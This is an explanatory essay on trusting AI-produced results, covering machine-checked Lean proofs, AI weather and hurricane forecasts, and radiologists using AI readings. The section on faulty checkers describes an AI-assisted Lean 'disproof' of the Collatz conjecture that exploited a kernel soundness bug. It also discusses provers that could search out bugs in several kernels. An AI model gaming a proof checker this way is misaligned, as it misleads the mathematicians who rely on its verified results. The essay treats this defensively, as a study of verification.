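When Lean compiles a proof, it runs the tactics, passes the results to the kernel and reports any errors. The size of the code made this difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Jay reports that the Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer.

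Sutherland's machine finished without errors on the first day. By the next afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities.

### The comparison tool

A theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" in a library that compiles might still state something else. Code anywhere in the 17 million lines could have redefined a symbol so that the statement looked right but was trivial. Comparator, the official tool for ruling this out, works with two sets of files.

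The first set, the challenge, is short. It imports only Mathlib and states the theorems with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder, instead of proofs. The second set, the solution, is the entire proof. Comparator checks that the theorem statements, and every definition they use, are the same in both sets. A person who wants to know what Alpöge proved then needs to read only the challenge and the relevant parts of Mathlib.

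Comparator also checks which axioms the proof uses. Without this check, a prover could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary Mathlib proofs also use. Comparator then passes the solution to one or more kernels. Con-leche has its own independently written version of the comparison, and both tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

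### Several kernels

Lean's kernel has had bugs, so it might accept an invalid proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that testing is poor at finding such bugs, because they are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. It recommends checking proofs with kernels that other people have written from scratch, and presents one.

The Riemann proof passed several kernels. Nanoda is written in Rust, and Jay lists others in C# and Java. A false proof could pass them all only if it triggered a bug in every one. Their agreement is much better evidence than agreement between Stockfish and Leela, because the kernels were written separately, while Stockfish's developers trained it on Leela's evaluations. But the kernels aren't completely independent. Lean4lean is written in Lean, and all the kernels implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could affect every one. Con-leche and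 another checker, con-ron, address this with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Some of the checks didn't work the first time. Five files reached lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland's log records this as different from a rejection. The current version of con-leche accepted the proof.

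Compiling Lean code can run programs hidden in it, which might interfere with the checker. The kernels therefore checked an exported copy of the proof that contains only data.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who reports a successful check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Claude had also helped to write the proof, but the verdicts came from the kernels, and Sutherland posted the exported proof and the commands so that others could repeat the checks without Claude. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on a large machine.

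Checking soon became easier still. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Jay reports that it compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator the next day, and all six kernels accepted it.

### What the certificate leaves out

None of these checks explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, listed three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

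| Result | Formal proof in Lean? | How far people had digested it |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions of the Euler equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time | Yes | A human-readable proof |
| The same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction | Yes | Strategy broadly clear, but the paper needed proper rewriting |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Lean code only |

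All three had a formal proof, so the order reflects how well people understood them, not how likely they were to be correct. Understanding is useful even when correctness is settled, because mathematicians who know which idea makes a proof work can try it on other problems, simplify it, or see where it would fail. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard telling The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also reports that Tao argued in a lecture last summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs.

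They have started on this one. An analysis that Jay describes found that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the original 17 million lines of code, though that is still more than a million lines. Most of the remaining code builds tools the argument needs, many of them from established theories that Mathlib didn't yet contain.

Rubinstein has used Claude and two other AI models to write a 265-page draft guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers can use it to see how parts of the argument fit together, but they still have to rely on Lean for the conclusion. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of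 the Riemann hypothesis*).

### Is the check an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. De Toffoli and Duede similarly argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have a special status because a mathematician can, in principle, check one alone instead of taking someone's word for it.

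Friedman is right about most mathematicians. They haven't run the kernels or read Mathlib's definitions, and many wouldn't know how. Tao helped launch a registry of Lean-verified results in August, partly because people who aren't experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a collection of code proves what its authors claim (Tao, 2026, *Palomar*).

But mathematicians already accept most theorems on authority. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* points out that nobody can verify every result they use, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. In the Riemann case, they have to trust that a short statement is right and that at least one of several kernels works, but they don't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. Specialists can test both the statement and the kernels, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the kernel checks. This goes a long way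 towards meeting De Toffoli and Duede's condition, since one person can check the proof alone, though only by trusting a computer and not by following the argument.

A proof that people can read isn't necessarily more reliable. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo may be able to repair them, and Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than planned. Still, on 21 November mathematicians had much better grounds for relying on the proof that nobody had read than on Masullo's.

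## Mathematics: how a machine-checked proof can still mislead

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to vouch for once its proof had compiled. Mathlib already had a vetted definition of it, nobody had published a written proof that readers could confuse with the checked one, and a few weeks earlier Lean had gained a kernel that was proved sound. Other results from 2026 lacked one or more of these advantages.

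### The statement may not be the theorem

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which accidentally allows zeros, takes one line of Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean compiles this statement because it is well-formed. But the statement is false, so a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof. People therefore tend to notice a slip that makes a theorem false when they try to prove the theorem.

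A proof checker won't catch a mistake in a theorem's statement if the mistake just makes the theorem easier to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* and every integer *n* ≥ 3. Suppose someone instead wrote that for any positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*, the inequality holds for some *n* ≥ 3. This has a very short proof. If *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, then *c* is larger than both *a* and *b*, so *c*⁴ = *ca*³ + *cb*³ > *a*⁴ + *b*⁴, and the inequality holds for *n* = 4. The checker would rightly accept this proof, and a hurried reader might mistake the result for Fermat's Last Theorem.

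Someone fluent in Lean can read such a short statement in seconds. Other statements are much longer because Mathlib lacks the concepts they use. Buzzard's guide on Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

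Mathlib doesn't define most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. As of 12 November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If one definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But this argument doesn't work for a definition that is too loose. If a definition covered some extra groups as well as the right one, every finite simple group would still be on the list, so the theorem would still be true.

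Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw that there was Lean code but didn't read it could easily trust the whole conjecture because Lean had checked part of it.

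Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files that support claims on that website. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files prove.

### The checked proof may not be the written one

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite in finite time. Hales notes that this result, unlike the later one on Tao's list, allows an outside force to act on the fluid. An internal model produced the written proof, which is 166 pages long according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

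Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't certify the 166 pages.

In this kind of translation, an AI model starts with a formal statement and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the draft proves the statement, not whether it follows the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

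Bastounis and colleagues showed this by giving ChatGPT a wrong proof of the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who knew only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

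They then found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an equation *N*φ = *F*, in which *N* takes the rate of change in a fixed direction and φ is the unknown function. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest size that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The two versions are

written proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C* and *K* don't depend on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of *F*.

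Both arguments split *F* into waves of different frequencies *k* and add up their contributions. Each extra derivative of *F* shrinks the bound on a contribution by a factor of about |*k*|, but solving the equation can enlarge that bound by one such factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of about 1/|*k*|³, and five leave 1/|*k*|⁴. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so both arguments work.

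The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions must be identical, the written proof bounds an integral involving their pressures. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and the Lean proof uses a substantially different argument to reach it. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

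Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches between the two don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another problem can't rely on the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined, which all require five derivatives. The mathematician could use the weaker version or check the written proof.

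Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. Their argument concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it implies little about how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Comparing a particular passage with its translation can be quick. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in less than four minutes, though confirming its answers by hand took much longer.

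### The checker may be wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, one of the separate kernels that later checked the Riemann proof.

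*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had skipped a check. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition, and some parts of the original could disappear before the kernel had examined them. Someone could put a meaningless expression in one of those parts and use it to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

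Mathematicians writing Lean in the ordinary way couldn't have triggered this exploit by accident, because another part of Lean catches the bad expression. The exploit had to send the definition directly to the kernel. Even Comparator, the official tool for checking untrustworthy proofs, didn't prevent it, according to the Lean release notes (2026).

Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the same bad expression through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

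When two kernels accept the same proof, their agreement is weaker evidence if the prover may be searching for bugs, because it could build a proof that exploits a bug in each kernel. The kernels may also share code. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its code was adapted from the official one.

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report on 28 July. Two days later, *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Some other proof assistants build complicated definitions outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so a mistake there can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

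Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to help find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof that anyone was relying on, but the result is good evidence that a second kernel helps.

A fake proof can look verified even when the kernel isn't faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with blue check marks beside it. The proof exploited a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text.

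### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean has come with four additional kernels since October, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Two of the four, con-leche and con-ron, have soundness proofs.

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a way to interpret them all as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true under any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but it depends on three assumptions.

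1. The set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier result of this kind that assumes the standard axioms plus the existence of certain extremely large infinite sets.

2. The official Lean kernel was right to accept con-leche's soundness proof. The guarantee is therefore not completely independent of that kernel. But for a false theorem to get through, the official kernel would have to be wrong about this proof, and con-leche would have to contain a mistake that the false theorem exploits.

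3. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program works correctly. Con-ron reduces this risk. It is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The additional kernels protect mathematicians from something AI models could do but so far are not known to do unprompted.

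### Papers without a formal proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted problems instead of papers and found complete Lean proofs for 42%. OpenAI cautioned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

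Someone found an error in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts within a day of their release. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew all three papers, none of which had Lean code. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

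Roughly 400 of the papers had no Lean code, so the three withdrawals are less than 1% of them. Buzzard still counted only three in mid-November. This is encouraging, but the true error rate could be higher, because the count includes only mistakes that someone has found. A paper that nobody has read closely would look as reliable in this count as one that several specialists had checked.

Mathematicians have no agreed scale for trusting such papers. Leech and colleagues assess major results partly by whether they have a formal proof and whether they depend on other unconfirmed papers. Combining these criteria with Buzzard's question about the statement gives a rough order, from most to least trustworthy.

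| What supports the main result | What a reader still has to check or trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A Lean proof, with a short statement that uses Mathlib's definitions | A few lines of Lean | The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 |
| A Lean proof, with a statement that needs many new definitions | Thousands of lines of definitions | Axiom's classification of finite simple groups |
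| A Lean proof of a lesser result | The written argument for the rest | Lech's conjecture |
| A written proof only | The whole argument | The paper with the sign error |
| A written proof that uses other unchecked papers | Several whole arguments | The two papers that depended on it |

The result in the top row was a major advance in October, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since surpassed it. Its formal statement is only nine lines long, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

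Relying on other papers can lower confidence in a proof. OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers concerns whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof uses two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of three such papers independently has a 95% chance of being correct, there is about an 86% chance that all three are correct.

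A paper can also move up the table. OpenAI plans to publish more Lean proofs as it obtains them, and anyone can test the existing ones. Buzzard expects the proofs to pass his four tests, but as of 12 November, for many of the papers, nobody had finished running those tests.

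## Weather: forecasts that cannot be checked in advance but are scored every day

Unlike a mathematical proof, a hurricane forecast can't be checked before people have to decide whether to leave, but they can check how earlier forecasts turned out. The US National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes the errors of its individual Atlantic forecasts going back to 1970.

### Physics-based and learned models

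A physics-based model starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion for the air in short time steps.

A learned model uses a neural network instead of solving these equations. Its developers train the network to predict each past analysis from an earlier one. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, published in the newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), that the network takes its own predictions as input to forecast several days ahead. A forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

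Learned models still depend on physics-based ones. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and start their forecasts from analyses that ECMWF produces with its physics-based system. If an analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, both kinds of model may start with the same mistake.

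Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 35 of 50 members predict rain in Paris on Friday, the ensemble gives a 70% chance of rain.

### Scoring a 70% chance of rain

A single dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, so meteorologists score many forecasts together. The most common score for yes/no events is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives rain a probability *p*, the score for that day is (1 − *p*)² if it rains and *p*² if it doesn't. The final score is the average over all days, and lower is better. Here are three invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 70 of them wet:

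| Forecaster | Forecasts | Wet days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% every day | 70 of 100 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 60 days, 40% on the other 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0.15 |
| C | 100% every day | 70 of 100 | 0.30 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B scores better because it can partly tell the wet days from the dry ones. Meteorologists would say that B has a skill of 29% relative to A (1 − 0.15/0.21 ≈ 0.29).

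Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of rain is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Human forecasters pass such tests too. The hurricane center's staff estimate the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared 664 of these Atlantic forecasts from 2025 with what happened. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but seven-day probabilities of 10% to 30% were somewhat too low.

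### Learned models catch up

In 2022 and 2023, learned models such as Pangu-Weather and GraphCast began to match or beat the average error of ECMWF's physics-based model, which is widely considered the best in the world. ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025 and added a 51-member ensemble in July. ECMWF's "2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback" reports that AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables several days ahead.

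ECMWF still runs its physics-based ensemble alongside the learned one. The physics-based ensemble works on a 9 km grid, compared with 31 km for the learned one at launch, and ECMWF calls the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail.

### DeepMind against the official hurricane forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the hurricane center predicts the storm's track (where its center will be) and intensity (its strongest sustained wind) up to five days ahead. In 2025 the hurricane center's forecasters first used AI weather models in real time, including a cyclone model from Google DeepMind. Cangialosi and colleagues later compared the average of DeepMind's ensemble with the official forecasts. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km) and intensity errors in knots.

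| Average error in 2025 | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic track, DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic track, US physics-based model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
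| Atlantic intensity, official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic intensity, DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's Atlantic track errors were 15% to 18% lower than the official ones over the first three days of the forecast. The official forecasters had access to DeepMind's predictions for most of the season, so on average they would have done better over those days by copying its track. Copying its intensity forecasts in the eastern Pacific would have made theirs worse.

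The forecasters couldn't have known this when the season began, because the model had no operational record. Even the full season is a modest sample, since the five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, many for the same storms.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which announced the model's open release, says the model can give an extra day of warning. That is fair relative to the GFS, since DeepMind's two-day Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than the GFS's one-day forecasts. Compared with the official Atlantic forecasts, the gain over the first three days was closer to half a day.

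The result has held up so far in 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary figures showing that DeepMind again had lower track errors than the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main physics-based ensembles had put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

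### How forecasters use the models

The National Hurricane Center tested AI tools thoroughly before using any of them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters then started using the tools for guidance as they gained experience during the season. WUWF's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reports that forecasters used the tools alongside physics-based models, satellite analysis and their own judgment.

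Some of this weighing is automatic. HCCA, one of the center's main aids, combines several models according to their past performance and is designed to correct their known biases. In 2025 it had lower track errors than the GFS at every range, although DeepMind alone usually did better.

A good record for one quantity may not carry over to another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AIFS predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based counterpart in 2025 but showed basically no skill on intensity. ECMWF's physics-based model also struggles with intensity. Its average two-day error in the Atlantic was 24.3 knots, worse than the 22.9 knots of a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that DeepMind's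 developers also trained their model on 45 years of tropical cyclone records, which may be why it predicts intensity much better. A forecaster can therefore reasonably follow AIFS on a storm's track while ignoring its intensity forecast.

Forecasters also have reasons not to copy the most accurate model. Emergency managers struggle to plan if the predicted landfall moves back and forth every six hours. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official track forecasts from 2023 to 2025 changed less from one forecast to the next than those of the leading physics-based models and HCCA.

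The official forecasts also detected more cases of rapid intensification (an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in a day) than the models available in real time did. But most of that three-year sample predates DeepMind's model, so it is weak evidence that people still have an advantage over that model in detecting these cases.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether learned models can predict weather beyond anything in their training data. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later values that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time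 separately.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Over all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every range, and the gap was widest for short-range forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, especially when the old record was broken by a wide margin. The pattern was the same in 2018. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training.

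Other researchers have since shown that much of this pattern could arise without such a cap. Suppose the record is 40 °C and Friday is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 39 °C, even if it has learned the odds perfectly, so it will miss the record if Friday reaches 42 °C. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes predict 42 °C.

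Scoring only the days when a record fell also ignores false alarms. A model that predicted a record every day would never miss one. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, and HRES also came out ahead in their additional tests that counted false alarms or selected events by the forecasts. But Zhang then co-wrote a follow-up, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. These are its results for heat records in 2022:

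| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't happen | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES misses fewer records partly because it predicts many more of them. A health service that would much rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave might prefer HRES, while one that can tolerate few false alarms might prefer Aurora. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather's the least informative.

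### Do learned ensembles have the same weakness?

Zhang and colleagues expected that learned ensembles would probably struggle with records too, because they learn from the same historical data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested this for heat in 2022 by comparing two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ones.

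These comparisons used ECMWF's operational analyses as the truth. At 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles still did better than the physics-based ensemble, but they missed many of the station records. About half were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A forecaster using the best available ensemble should still expect some records to fall outside its range.

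It is uncertain which heat records were broken in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799 and the operational analyses 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues think the operational analyses are more reliable, and the station results support this view.

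The evidence on wind records is less settled. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on a coarser grid. In forecasts two days ahead, three of them beat the physics-based ensemble by 16% to 19% on a score that covers both the chance of a wind record and its size. The fourth, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble. At ten days, two of the three lost their advantage for winds far beyond the old record.

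The evidence now favours learned ensembles for ordinary heat records, but it doesn't support replacing physics-based models for every kind of extreme. The single forecasts that Zhang and colleagues tested also underestimate records.

### Why daily scores reveal little about the rarest events

Zhang and colleagues' test covered about 179 million combinations of place and time in 2020, and roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model's typical temperature error were 2 °C but doubled to 4 °C on those records, its overall root mean square error would rise from 2 °C to about 2.003 °C. Forecasters would not notice that increase in the daily scores, and a tiny improvement on ordinary days would more than offset it.

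Researchers can evaluate forecasts of records separately, but they have few extreme cases to study. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2022, only 28 combinations of place and time broke the heat record by more than twice the local year-to-year variation, and some of these may belong to the same heatwave. At this threshold, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead because it predicted fewer extreme records that didn't happen. Its error on the 28 actual records was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

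Developers can study such cases without waiting for more disasters by removing the strongest events from the training data, retraining the model and testing whether it can still predict them. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of this kind in which the learned model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. They also cite GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which may have been possible because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. A good forecast of a local record may therefore not show that a model can predict weather unlike anything in its training data from any region, which is the more worrying case.

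## Medicine: doctors who do not know when to overrule the system

A radiologist who ignores an AI's warning about a chest X-ray may never find out whether that was wise, whereas a forecaster who ignores a model's storm track learns within days. If the radiologist clears the patient, often nobody orders the tests that would reveal a mistake, and many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an enlarged heart, which doctors can confirm only with imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Doctors therefore learn much less about the patients they send home than about the ones they investigate.

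### Radiologists with a better reader's opinion

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read the chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 X-rays, which had no access to clinical histories. The true diagnoses were unavailable, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

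The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did reduce their average error by 4%. A statistically ideal combination of their unaided answers and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Average performance stayed flat because gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. Radiologists improved when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also got worse on cases they had confidently judged normal without the AI.

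### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared readings of the same X-ray by the same radiologist with and without the AI. They fitted the equation

log(final odds) = *b* × (AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

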